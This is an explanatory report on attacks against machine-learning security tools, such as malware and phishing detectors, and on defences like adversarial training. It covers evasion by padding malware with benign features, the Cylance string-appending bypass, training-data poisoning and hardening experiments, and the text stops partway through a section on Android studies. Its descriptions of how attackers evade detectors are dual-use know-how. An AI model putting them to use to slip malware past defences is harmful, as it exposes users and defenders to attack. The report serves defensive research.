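# Adversarial training, explanations and human oversight as defences for machine-learning security tools

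## What are machine-learning security tools, and how are they attacked?

Machine-learning security tools are programs that sort files, network traffic, emails or web pages into malicious and harmless, using a rule that an algorithm fitted to past examples. Older antivirus products rely more heavily on signatures, which are fixed patterns of bytes that an analyst extracted from known malware (malicious software). The main appeal of a fitted rule is that it can also catch malware that nobody has catalogued yet. However, the rule depends on statistical regularities that an attacker can deliberately disturb. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them.

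A malware detector analyses a program, or a log of what the program did when it ran, and scores how closely it resembles malware. A network intrusion detector analyses packets, or more often a summary of each connection (how long it lasted, how many bytes went each way), and scores the connection. A phishing filter scores an email or web page for signs that it imitates a bank or an employer to steal passwords, using its text, its links and sometimes an image of the page. If the score is above a threshold, the tool blocks the input or raises an alert, which may go to a security analyst who has many others to review.

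### From file to alert

Take an Android torch app that secretly sends text messages to premium numbers, and suppose that it reaches DREBIN, a malware detector from 2014 that researchers have used as a test case ever since. DREBIN practises static analysis, which means that it examines the app's files without running them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe the procedure. DREBIN checks the app for a long list of components, such as permissions, web addresses, background services and strings, and writes 1 for each component that is present and 0 for each that is absent. This row of ones and zeros is the feature vector, x, and the feature space is the set of all such vectors. A linear support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, then multiplies each entry by a weight fitted during training and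 adds up the results:

h(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If the sum is positive, the detector labels the app "malicious". In an example with invented numbers, the permission to send texts has a weight of 1.2, a suspicious web address 0.9 and a common advertising component −0.4, and the constant b is −1.0. The torch app scores 0.7, so the detector raises an alert. The attacker then adds two more components that mostly occur in harmless apps, each with a weight of −0.5. The score drops to −0.3 and the app passes, although it still sends the messages.

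Other detectors use dynamic analysis. They run the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no damage, and record its API calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or change a setting. This takes longer than reading the file, but it works better on code that its author has scrambled to hide its purpose.

### Evasion and poisoning

The padded torch app is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes a malicious input so that a trained detector classifies it as harmless. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data or labels from which the detector learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the two by timing, with poisoning happening during training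 and evasion after deployment.

Researchers also classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features the detector extracts but not its weights. Few real criminals have white-box knowledge, but researchers test against it because it approximates the worst case and because a defence that depends on secrecy tends not to last. For the same reason, they use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Black-box attacks can still be practical, since recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples against it and try them on the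 real target, where they often work too.

Forms of poisoning differ in what the attacker controls. In label flipping, the attacker inserts training examples with wrong labels, such as malware marked as harmless. Crude label flipping may require mislabelling a large share of the training data, and a defender who monitors ordinary accuracy will usually notice the general decline. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies manipulated samples that someone else labels correctly. This is realistic for malware because anyone can upload files to the threat-intelligence platforms from which detectors learn, and antivirus engines label those files.

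A backdoor is a poisoning attack with a trigger. The attacker plants a chosen pattern in some training samples so that the model learns to treat the pattern as a sign of harmless software, and later lets through any malware that carries it. The attacker must therefore influence both the training data and the inputs at deployment. Backdoors can use flipped or correct labels, so they overlap with label-flipping and clean-label poisoning. They are harder to notice than indiscriminate poisoning because the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger need not fall.

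In practice, the line between correct and wrong labels is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues demonstrate label spoofing, in which they embed tiny malicious-looking patterns in harmless apps so that antivirus engines label the apps as malware. An attacker can thus get wrong labels into the training set without changing any labels directly. Defenders can't avoid this by no longer collecting outside data, because malicious and harmless programs both change over time, a process known as concept drift, and a detector grows less accurate unless it is retrained.

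### Why a changed vector may match no program

Evasion can be written as an optimisation problem. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to the feature vector x that makes x + δ score as harmless as possible, within limits such as "features may be added but not removed". To attack a victim, however, the attacker needs a real program, not just a vector. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of real programs the problem space. There is no general way to reverse the step from program to vector, because many programs can share one vector and some vectors match no program.

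Even when a suitable program exists, building it changes other features. For example, if the optimisation recommends adding an API call, that call needs valid parameters, the parameters need code to construct them, and that code may import further components, each with its own entry in the vector. Pierazzi and colleagues call these by-products side-effect features, η. The finished program therefore has the vector x + δ + η instead of x + δ. The attacker generally cannot compute η in advance, and η may raise or lower the score.

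They set four conditions on a problem-space attack. First, the attacker must be able to make the change automatically using available transformations, which for compiled programs often means adding code without removing any. Second, the altered program must behave as the original did. No procedure can prove in general that two programs behave alike, so researchers run tests and compare the results. Third, and most subjectively, the change must be plausible, meaning that a person who inspects the altered object should take it for an ordinary example of its kind. Fourth, the change must survive preprocessing, the routine cleaning (such as removing dead code) that may happen before the model receives the input.

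Earlier attacks on Android detectors fell short of these conditions. Grosse and colleagues added entries only to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions. This leaves the app's behaviour intact, but a filter that deletes unused permissions undoes the attack. Rosenberg and colleagues' attack left traces that simple checks can find without machine learning. Yang and colleagues' method could change what the app does, which may explain why many of the mutated apps failed.

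Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the same limits. The reverse holds if the attacker can transform the object to produce any permitted change of features exactly, which is roughly true of image pixels and rarely true of software. In experiments on defences, a high attack success rate in feature space may therefore overstate the danger, because some of the successful vectors may not correspond to any working object. An adversarial example that does correspond to a working malicious object is called a realizable example.

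Attackers can meet these conditions, though doing so is difficult. The same researchers took working pieces of code from harmless apps, along with the statements needed to set up their parameters, and inserted them into malware. In tests on a dataset of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the modified malware evaded DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a variant of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker must make more changes. Each evasive app took minutes to produce.

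### Counting successes and failures

Most experiments on these tools report a few rates calculated from counts like the following, which are invented for illustration.

| Inputs | Total | Flagged as malicious | Passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, unaltered | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 |
| The 950 caught programs, after an evasion attack | 950 | 380 | 570 |

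The top two rows describe clean performance, which is how well the detector does on inputs that nobody has altered to fool it. It catches 950 of 1,000 malicious programs, a true-positive rate (or recall) of 95%. It flags 10 of 10,000 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 950 of 960, or 99%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 97%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 99.5%, but this makes the detector look better than it is, because a tool that labelled every program harmless would still reach 91% on these inputs. Like accuracy, precision depends on the proportion of programs that are malicious. If only one program in a thousand were malicious, about half of the same detector's alerts would be wrong.

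The bottom row shows the attack success rate, 570 of 950 or 60%, and its complement, robust accuracy, 40%. These figures leave out the 50 malicious programs that the detector missed without any attack. Counting them as successes would raise the attack success rate to 62%, and studies differ in which denominator they use. The detection threshold also matters. Lowering it catches more malware but also causes more false alarms, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate.

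### A behaviour-based detector evaded by programs that run

Dynamic analysis might escape the problem, because malware must eventually do its work. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) tested this with a tool that rewrites Windows programs. They faced a difficulty that static attacks avoid, because malware seldom behaves identically twice. Network conditions, the timing of parallel tasks and deliberate dormancy all change the recorded sequence of API calls, so a disguise computed for one run can fail on the next.

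The researchers first ran each sample five times in a sandbox. An algorithm then used the gradients of a neural-network detector, which show how its score responds to small changes, to choose extra API calls and the positions where they would lower the score most. Because the recorded sequences varied between runs, the algorithm worked either on the longest one or on all of them together. The tool patched the program's machine code to make the extra calls, with valid parameters, and left the original calls in place. The researchers then ran the patched program five more times and counted an evasion only if the detector classified the new recording as benign.

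The white-box test targeted a detector whose designers had reported 97% accuracy and 98% recall. In feature space, where the attack changed only recorded sequences, it succeeded in 97 to 99% of cases and added about 27 to 30 calls on average. After re-execution, success ranged from 57 to 99%. The 99% figure comes from 72 successes in 73 runs, under the tightest limit on added calls and with programs that offered only a few types of call to insert. The results under the loosest limits seem a better guide because they cover many more runs. There, the attack succeeded in 57% of 1,414 runs with the longest-sequence strategy and 65% of 1,571 runs with the other.

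For the black-box test, Digregorio and colleagues computed the changes against one detector and tried the patched programs on another, which they had not queried. The programs evaded the second detector in 47 to 63% of runs. However, that detector failed to recognise the original malware at the threshold its designers recommended, which has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers therefore lowered the threshold until it flagged between 10 and 32.5% of harmless programs, more false alarms than most organisations would tolerate. This makes the result weak evidence about any product in use, though it is still decent evidence that such changes carry over from one model to another.

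On the four conditions, the tool uses only available transformations, and program behaviour survived in 89% of cases. The researchers counted behaviour as preserved if calls common to all the original runs still appeared after patching. This is a reasonable proxy, but it does not confirm that ransomware, for example, still encrypted its victim's files. The researchers regard 89% as a lower bound, because natural variation between runs can look like damage. They leave to future work a filter that removes calls with no effect, so whether the changes would survive preprocessing remains an open question.

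### Attacks outside the laboratory

In the best-documented bypass of a commercial product, researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced on 18 July 2019 that they could fool CylancePROTECT, a neural-network antivirus product, by appending strings from a video game to the end of a malicious file. According to SC Media, Cylance had whitelisted certain executables from the game, perhaps to avoid false alarms, and the model had become biased towards files that resembled them. In its own account, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Skylight claims that the method worked on all of the top ten malware of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, gives a reported success rate of about 85% and Cylance's internal figure of 50%. The method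 took little effort because the attacker did not have to rewrite the malware.

Cylance patched the product by 21 July. It added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features most open to manipulation. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the particular strings but judged that the remaining features "almost certainly" left room for similar tricks, and it advised vendors to keep signatures and rules alongside the model. Vassilev and colleagues class the case as a demonstration that did not lead to real-world attacks.

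At least one case of poisoning in malware detection has been documented. It happened on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and many antivirus engines give their verdicts. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual surge of samples from one ransomware family. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, somebody had used a tool called metame to generate mutated variants of a single original file. Beek's *added VirusTotal case-study* (2020), an early record of the incident for the ATLAS catalogue of the US research organisation MITRE, reports that several vendors began to classify the variants as that ransomware, although most of the variants would not run. The labels were clearly corrupted, but it is harder to say how much this harmed any particular detector.

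Attackers have also tried to poison spam filters. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails in several campaigns to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour. They still describe poisoning as difficult in practice, and note that these attackers all exploited systems that continuously updated themselves on newly received data.

The clearest evidence of evasion by real criminals concerns phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose study the NIST taxonomy summarises, examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain and passed to analysts, and found 100 adversarial examples. These figures cannot be used to estimate how often evasion succeeds, because pages that fooled the detector completely never reached the analysts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation common in the research literature.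 A defence that withstands gradient-guided attacks in the laboratory will therefore not necessarily stop the attacks that criminals use. The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) still lists the evasion of malware detectors among the ways attackers avoid detection.

### What the three defences are for

Adversarial training aims to make a model classify disguised inputs correctly by generating such inputs during training and adding them, correctly labelled, to the training data. Explanations, such as scores for how much each feature contributed to a verdict (feature attributions), should let people notice when the verdict rests on something irrelevant, like strings from a video game. Under human oversight, analysts review uncertain cases and label new data, so that they can correct mistakes before the model is next trained.

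## How does adversarial training work on programs and network traffic?

In adversarial training, an attack searches for the most damaging way to disguise each malicious input, and repeats the search whenever the detector changes. The standard formulation comes from image recognition, where *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates the contest between attacker and defender as a single optimisation problem. Malware researchers have since adapted it to programs.

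### The min-max objective

The defender wants to solve

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. As before, x is the feature vector and δ is the attacker's change to it. The correct label is y (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless), and θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model, such as the weights in DREBIN. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model is. It is close to zero when the model confidently gives the correct label, and it grows as the model becomes more confident in the wrong one. S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, so the inner maximum is the largest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change. E averages that loss over D, the population of programs or connections that the detector will meet, although in practice the defender has to use the training set instead.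 The defender then looks for the θ that makes this average as small as possible.

If the worst-case loss for an input is close to zero, no allowed change to that input can fool the model, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. This is the main advantage of training against the worst case over patching a detector against known attacks one at a time. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020) applies the same reasoning to malware, arguing that a detector trained against the optimal attack should also withstand weaker ones. But the defender rarely knows the true worst-case loss. An attack searches for it, and a search that ends with a low loss may have missed the change that raises the loss most.

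Much of the work of adapting adversarial training to malware is choosing S, the set of changes the attacker may make. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) represents each Windows program as 22,761 bits, each recording whether the program uses a particular API call found in the dataset. The attacker may add calls but not remove them, so that the malware keeps working. A program with the vector [1, 0, 0] can therefore stay as it is or become [1, 1, 0], [1, 0, 1] or [1, 1, 1]. Each further absent call doubles the number of possible versions. A defender cannot train on all of them and needs an attack that quickly finds the damaging ones.

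Al-Dujaili and colleagues maximise the loss only for malware and leave harmless programs unaltered in training, reasoning that developers of harmless programs don't want them classified as malicious. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) adds the loss on the original inputs to the training objective, so the model keeps learning from undisguised malware too.

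### One training round

The procedure of Al-Dujaili and colleagues shows how the two halves of the objective fit together:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled programs, some malicious and some harmless.
2. Attack the detector in its current state. For each malicious program, search the allowed changes for the version that raises the loss most.
3. Replace the malicious programs with their disguised versions and keep the label "malicious".
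4. Adjust θ by one small step that lowers the loss on this batch, then start again with the next batch.

A disguised malicious program is still malicious, so the defender knows its label without asking an analyst. But the training takes a lot of computation because the attacks are run again for every batch. With 22,800 training programs, batches of 16 and 150 passes through the data, this experiment had more than 200,000 rounds, each with its own attacks of 50 steps.

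Changing θ in step 4 may also change which disguise is worst. Even so, if the loss function is smooth, a small enough step that reduces the loss on the current worst disguise will also reduce the worst-case loss. This follows from Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and the attack only approximates the worst disguise, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

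### How the attack chooses its changes

The usual attack for step 2 is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats the following update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

Here xᵗ is the disguised vector after t steps. The gradient ∇ₓL measures, for each feature, how quickly the loss would rise if that feature increased. Because the step uses only the gradient's sign, every feature moves by the same small amount, α, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the step leaves S, the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed vector. For images, S usually allows each pixel to change by at most ε.

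PGD could get stuck at a weak disguise, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were very close together. This is decent evidence that, for images, PGD finds disguises nearly as effective as any that gradients can find, though it doesn't rule out a rare, much more effective one.

Limiting how far each feature can change makes little sense when features are zeros and ones. An app either requests a permission or does not, so any limit below 1 forbids every change, while a limit of 1 lets the attacker flip all the features at once. Researchers therefore limit the number of changed features, measured by the ℓ₀ norm or Hamming distance. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) trained Android detectors against attacks that could change between 5 and 100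 of the 10,000 features in their version of DREBIN's feature space. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) instead has the attacker look for the fewest changes that get malware past the detector. Counting changes is a rough measure of effort, since adding a permission and adding a background service each count as one change even if the service takes far more work.

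The attack also needs a way to turn gradients into changes to whole features. One option is to let the features take fractional values during the search and round them at the end, restoring any original feature that the search removed. Al-Dujaili and colleagues tried this with a fixed cut-off and with a random cut-off for each feature. They also tried flipping only the most damaging feature at each step and keeping the most damaging version found. The choice of method matters because a detector can only learn from the disguises that the attack produces. Random rounding exposed the detector to about four times as many distinct malicious vectors as ordinary training did, while flipping one feature at a time exposed it to hardly any more.

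Connection summaries in network traffic are closer to images because durations and byte counts can change by small amounts, but these numbers depend on one another. For example, a connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes. If S lets each number vary by 10%, PGD might produce a summary with 5,500 bytes and an average of 450. Even with 11 packets, the most S allows, the average would be 500, so no connection within the limits has that summary. To obtain realizable examples, the defender should alter only quantities that the attacker controls, such as padding and timing, and recompute the rest.

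### Fresh examples or stored ones

A simpler method is to run an evasion attack once, add the resulting examples to the training set and retrain the detector. Bostani and colleagues call this adversarial retraining and distinguish it from adversarial training. Retraining may fix the weaknesses in the old detector that those examples exploit, but the new detector has its own weaknesses, which remain untested. In adversarial training, each new attack targets the updated detector.

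Researchers don't always make this distinction. Many of the malware studies that Bostani and colleagues reviewed used retraining, mostly as an addition to papers on new attacks. When a study reports that "adversarial training" failed or succeeded, it is worth checking when the researchers generated the examples and against which model.

*REPLICANT* (2026) describes an intermediate design for Android detectors, a loop of 15 rounds that each cover the whole dataset instead of a small batch. In each round, a new attacking program learns by trial and error which pieces of code to add to malware to evade the current detector. The researchers add every distinct adversarial example produced during this process to the training set and retrain the detector. When the attacker got the same amount of training each round, the number of new examples collapsed after five rounds because the detector had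 become harder to evade. Doubling the attacker's training every five rounds prevented this, so the defender has to train the attacker for longer as the detector improves.

### Altered vectors or working programs

The defender can generate examples in feature space or, much more slowly, in problem space. Bostani and colleagues report that attacks on Android detectors take 0.002 to 0.09 seconds per example in feature space and more than 200 seconds in problem space. At those speeds, one pass through 10,000 malicious apps, attacked one after another, would take at most 15 minutes in feature space and over three weeks in problem space.

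A shortcut is to measure in advance how each available code transformation changes the features, then search over combinations of those effects. This cut the time to about one second per example, but training a neural network this way could still take around 15 hours for each pass through the data. *REPLICANT* uses the same idea with 3,143 pieces of code that affect DREBIN's features, so every vector in its training corresponds to a change that an attacker could make to a real app.

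The time an attack takes also affects whether the defender can generate new examples during training. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a Windows detector that its operators update every month. An ordinary update took 0.24 hours, and generating new PGD examples for every batch raised this to between 0.71 and 1.08 hours. They also tested MalGuise, an attack that rewrites programs without changing what they do. Updates took 0.76 hours when only the recent malware was rewritten, but 18.4 hours when the older malware was rewritten as well, even with 30 attacks running in parallel. Li and colleagues ran MalGuise beforehand, against the undefended detector, and trained on the stored results. By the definition above, their MalGuise defences are therefore retraining, which matters when comparing them with the PGD defences.

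Detectors that read a program's raw bytes face the same bottleneck, as *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* points out. One compromise is to train on a lower-effort version of the attack that the defender expects. Lucas, Pai and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*. It made detectors more robust in most cases, according to CPS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023), a progress report on their project.

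The main reason to train on real programs, despite the extra effort, is that an unrealizable example may teach the detector to defend a region that no program can reach, making it less accurate elsewhere. In one comparison by Bostani and colleagues, a linear detector had an F1 score of 86.1% before adversarial training. Its score fell to 72.6% after training on PGD examples, but only to 85.1% after training on realizable ones. A deep neural network's score did not fall with either type of example. The case for realizable examples therefore seems much stronger for simple detectors, at least in terms of clean performance.

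### A worked example

A small linear detector like the one that scored the torch app, again with invented weights, shows how the method works and how it can go wrong. It flags any app that scores 1 or more. One malicious app has permission to send texts (1.5) and contacts a suspicious web address (0.5), so it scores 2.0. Three other components lower an app's score because they occur mostly in harmless apps: an advertising library (−0.8), a map (−0.6) and a payment library (−0.9).

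The attacker adds the advertising library and the map. The score falls to 0.6 and the malware passes. The defender then trains the detector on this disguised version with the label "malicious". When malware scores too low, training raises the weights of the features it contains, so the weights of the two added components move towards zero. Suppose they end up at −0.2 and −0.1. (In a real run the other two weights would rise as well, but the example holds them fixed for simplicity.) The disguised malware now scores 1.7, and the detector catches it.

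| App | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, unaltered | 2.0, flagged | 2.0, flagged |
| Malware with advertising and map | 0.6, passed | 1.7, flagged |
| Malware with advertising, map and payment | −0.3, passed | 0.8, passed |
| Legitimate messaging app with advertising and map | 0.1, passed | 1.2, flagged |

The training attack never used the payment library, so none of the disguised malware contained it and its weight is still −0.9. Adding it brings the score down to 0.8, and the malware evades detection again. The attacker can even leave out the map, since the payment and advertising libraries alone bring the score down to 0.9. The defender has blocked one disguise, but evasion still takes two added components, as it did before training.

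Adversarial training also affects ordinary users, because the detector now wrongly flags the messaging app. The app needs permission to send texts, and it used to pass because its advertising and map components outweighed that permission. Those components now count for little, so the app scores 1.2. Al-Dujaili and colleagues also found more false positives in their experiment. The rate was 8.2% with ordinary training and rose by up to 3.6 percentage points when they trained against attacks, although one attack left it unchanged. They suggest that disguised malware comes to resemble harmless programs, so a detector that learns to flag one will sometimes flag the other.

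This false alarm was avoidable. If the advertising and map weights added up to −0.7 instead of −0.3, the disguised malware would score 1.3 and the messaging app 0.8, and the detector would classify both correctly. This is possible because only the malware contacts the suspicious address. Without that difference, the two would have identical vectors, and no detector using these features could separate them, however it was trained.

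A linear detector also has just one weight per component, so it cannot treat an advertising library as a sign of safety in most apps but ignore it in apps that contact suspicious addresses. A neural network can learn such combinations, which may explain why Bostani and colleagues' deep network kept its F1 score. The researchers also suggest that a linear model may undo earlier corrections when it adapts to new examples. The size of a neural network matters too. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up giving every image the same label.

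### What the method assumes

Adversarial training assumes that the labels of its starting data are correct. Step 3 copies the label of each original program to its disguised version, so if a harmless app is labelled "malicious", the attack generates more mislabelled examples from it. If malware is labelled "harmless", the procedure never disguises it and trains the detector to let it through. Al-Dujaili and colleagues reduced this risk by using only programs flagged by either none of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal or more than half of them. This helps with accidental errors, but they left deliberate poisoning to future work.

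The method also assumes that the defender can specify S. *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (2018) acknowledges that defenders typically know neither which kinds of change an attacker will make nor how many features they will affect. It recommends covering a range, from large changes in a few features to small changes in many. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* similarly falls back on applying small changes to malware vectors without checking that a working program could have them. A wider S covers more possible attacks, but it also brings back unrealizable examples and may cause more false alarms. If S is too narrow, the attacker can use whatever it left out, like the payment library above. Hardened Android detectors have proved vulnerable to pieces of code that their training omitted.

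The attack used in training must be about as strong as the real one. Mądry and colleagues tested a shortcut that takes a single large gradient step instead of PGD's many small ones. When the allowed changes were large, the networks learned to recognise only the narrow set of images that the shortcut produced. They would have seemed secure in tests that used the shortcut alone, but they had no resistance to PGD.

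It is less clear what makes a training attack strong for malware. Bostani and colleagues found that the examples a detector gets most confidently wrong are not reliably the best to train on, even though the objective maximises loss. They compared PGD with JSMA, a gradient-based attack whose examples detectors misclassify less confidently. In 120 of 240 cases, training on JSMA examples gave better protection against realistic attacks than training on PGD examples. Their analysis suggests that it matters more whether the training attack alters the same features as the eventual attacker, which is hard for a defender to know in advance.

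## How much evasion does adversarial training prevent in malware detectors?

The earliest experiments on hardened malware detectors are a poor guide to real attacks. In 2017, Grosse and colleagues adapted the JSMA attack to Android malware to produce examples for retraining, but a simple filter undoes the changes it makes to an app's manifest. A year later, Al-Dujaili and colleagues generated new examples for every training batch, but these were lists of API calls rather than programs. Lucas and colleagues point out that Tong and colleagues' 2019 defence also relied on expert-designed features. According to Bostani and colleagues, most later studies hardened only one type of detector, usually a neural network, and many did not establish that their test attacks were realistic.

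Two larger experiments, one on compiled Windows programs and one on Android apps, give a better idea of how much evasion adversarial training prevents.

### Hardening a detector that reads raw bytes

In 2023, Lucas and colleagues hardened MalConv, a neural network that reads up to 2 MB of a program's raw bytes, so that no expert has to choose features for it. Before hardening, it caught 96.1% of the malware in their test set at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless programs. They used three attacks, all designed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged:

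- In-place replacement (IPR) rewrites instructions where they stand. For example, it can replace "add 24" with "subtract −24", or change the order of two instructions that don't depend on each other.
- Displacement (Disp) moves a block of code to another part of the file and connects it with jumps. It then fills the gap with instructions that do nothing, chosen because their bytes make the program look harmless.
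- The Kreuk attack, named after the lead author of the paper that introduced it, appends misleading bytes to the end of the file.

The Disp and Kreuk attacks could increase a file's size by 1%, 3% or 5%. All three attacks used the detector's gradients to choose their changes.

Each training batch contained four original programs and four that the researchers had disguised to evade the current version of the detector. One pass through the data took 55,000 batches, so it required 220,000 disguised programs. The original version of IPR needed 4,424 seconds per program, so a single worker would have taken about 31 years to disguise them all. Lucas and colleagues fixed inefficient code, spread the work over more than 140 workers on 13 servers, and limited the training attacks to between one and ten sweeps through each program. These changes cut the time for one pass to between one and ten days.

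The test used 100 malicious programs that the detector had not seen in training. The attacker knew everything about the hardened detector and could make up to 200 sweeps, far more than in training. An attack succeeded if the program's score fell below the threshold at which that detector flagged 0.1% of harmless programs. The table shows the best result against each attack.

| Attack | Success before hardening | Success after training on the same attack | Unaltered malware caught by that hardened detector | Success after training on all three attacks |
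|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disp | 90% | 5% | 94.6% | 14% |
| IPR | 26% | 6% | 95.2% | 13% |
| Kreuk | 84% | 30% | 90.1% | 21% |

The fall from 90% to 5% is impressive, especially as the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and much more time per program than the attack used in training. But it is the best result from dozens of training configurations, measured on only 100 programs. Lucas and colleagues repeated each attack five times, which reduces the effect of chance in the attack but not in the choice of programs. With 100 programs, a measured rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2 to 11%.

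Adversarial training reduced evasion less for the other attacks. IPR had succeeded only 26% of the time before training, so there was less evasion to prevent. Nearly a third of Kreuk attacks still worked after training on Kreuk examples. Compared with training on each attack alone, training on all three protected better against Kreuk but somewhat worse against the other two. Lucas and colleagues suggest that several detectors, each hardened against a different attack, may work better than one hardened against all of them.

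Training on one attack sometimes gave some protection against others. Training on ten-sweep Disp examples reduced the success rate of IPR from 26% to 13% and that of Kreuk from 84% to 55%. The likely reason for the effect on Kreuk is that it and Disp both insert blocks of bytes optimised to mislead the detector. Training on IPR, which inserts no such blocks, left Disp's success rate at 82% and did not reduce Kreuk's. The detector hardened against all three attacks also caught 49% of programs altered in other ways, such as by renaming or adding sections of the file, compared with 23% for the original detector.

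The search for damaging disguises was essential. When the researchers made the same kinds of change at random, Disp still succeeded 78% of the time, Kreuk 79%, and IPR as often as before. Adversarial training was also much better, both at stopping Disp and at catching ordinary malware, than an earlier defence they tested, which hides a random quarter of a program's executable bytes from the detector. That defence reduced Disp's success only from 86% to 65%, and it lowered the share of ordinary malware caught from 96% to 56%.

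### What hardening costs

The hardened detectors were worse at catching undisguised malware. Kreuk training lowered the detection rate from 96.1% to 90.1%, so the detector missed 9.9% of this malware instead of 3.9%, about two and a half times as much. After Disp training, it missed 5.4%.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much malware is disguised. The figures in the table imply that training on Disp catches more malware overall if at least about 2% of it uses that disguise. For Kreuk, the threshold is about 10%. These estimates assume that the test programs are typical, but Lucas and colleagues chose programs that the original detector recognised with high confidence. Few defenders know what share of the malware they face uses each disguise, and that share could rise quickly once an attack became widely available.

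Longer training reduced the loss in clean performance. After 10,000 batches, training on Disp had already cut the attack's average success rate to 21%, but the detector caught an average of only 89.8% of unaltered malware. After 55,000 batches, these averages were 14% and 94.8%. A defender who stops training as soon as robustness levels off would therefore lose more clean performance than necessary.

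Training on stronger examples did not always help. When Lucas and colleagues trained the detector on data that included Kreuk examples with file sizes increased by 3% and 5%, its clean performance fell to 17% and the same attack's success rose to 94%. This happened because a detector that confuses harmless programs with malicious ones needs a high threshold to keep false alarms at 0.1%, and malware can then easily score below it. Adversarial training can therefore reduce both clean performance and robustness, so treating the two only as a trade-off is misleading.

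The researchers repeated the IPR and Disp training on AvastNet, a similar detector that reads only the first 512 KB of a file. All three attacks worked better against AvastNet than against MalConv, perhaps because the altered bytes made up a larger share of what it read, but the training helped in the same pattern as it had for MalConv. All the programs were 32-bit. The attacks had to disassemble a program's code, so the researchers could disguise only programs that were not packed (compressed or encrypted to hide the code). The clean-performance figures also cover packed programs.

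The other main drawback is the amount of computation required. The same team's follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, estimates that the 2023 method needs between 12 and 463 days of processor time per detector, and about 174 days for the version hardened against all three attacks. Testing a detector takes up to another 35 days. These totals are for a single processor, so machines working in parallel can finish sooner, but a company would have to repeat the computation each time it retrained its detector.

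The follow-up proposes a method called GreedyBlock, which needed 91% less computation on average than the earlier method. It alters bytes to mislead the detector without checking that the program still runs, and discourages the detector from relying too heavily on a few bytes. The team reports that it reduced the strongest attack's success from a worst case of 100% to less than 20%, while the detector still caught over 95% of unaltered malware at the usual false-positive rate. If other teams can reproduce these results, computation will be a much weaker objection to hardening.

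Results with other Windows detectors are less encouraging. *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models for Windows PE Malware* (2024) retrained a detector based on decision trees with programs disguised by five attacks. It concludes that this can be effective against GAMMA, an attack that inserts sections from harmless programs into malware. Lobascio, Andresini and colleagues summarise the same experiments less favourably in *Adversarial Training to Improve Accuracy and Robustness of a Windows PE Malware* (2025), reporting slight gains against only GAMMA and one other attack, and a loss of accuracy on ordinary files. However, the disguised programs had been built to evade a different detector, MalConv, so the experiments provide little evidence about training against an attack that adapts to the detector being retrained.

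### Varying one ingredient at a time on Android

These uneven results suggest that the value of adversarial training depends on the detector and the details of the training. Bostani and colleagues used a framework called Rubik to investigate which details matter, in a study first posted in 2024 and since revised. They trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors over more than six months, usually changing one or two factors while holding the others fixed. Testing every combination would have required nearly 27,000 detectors.

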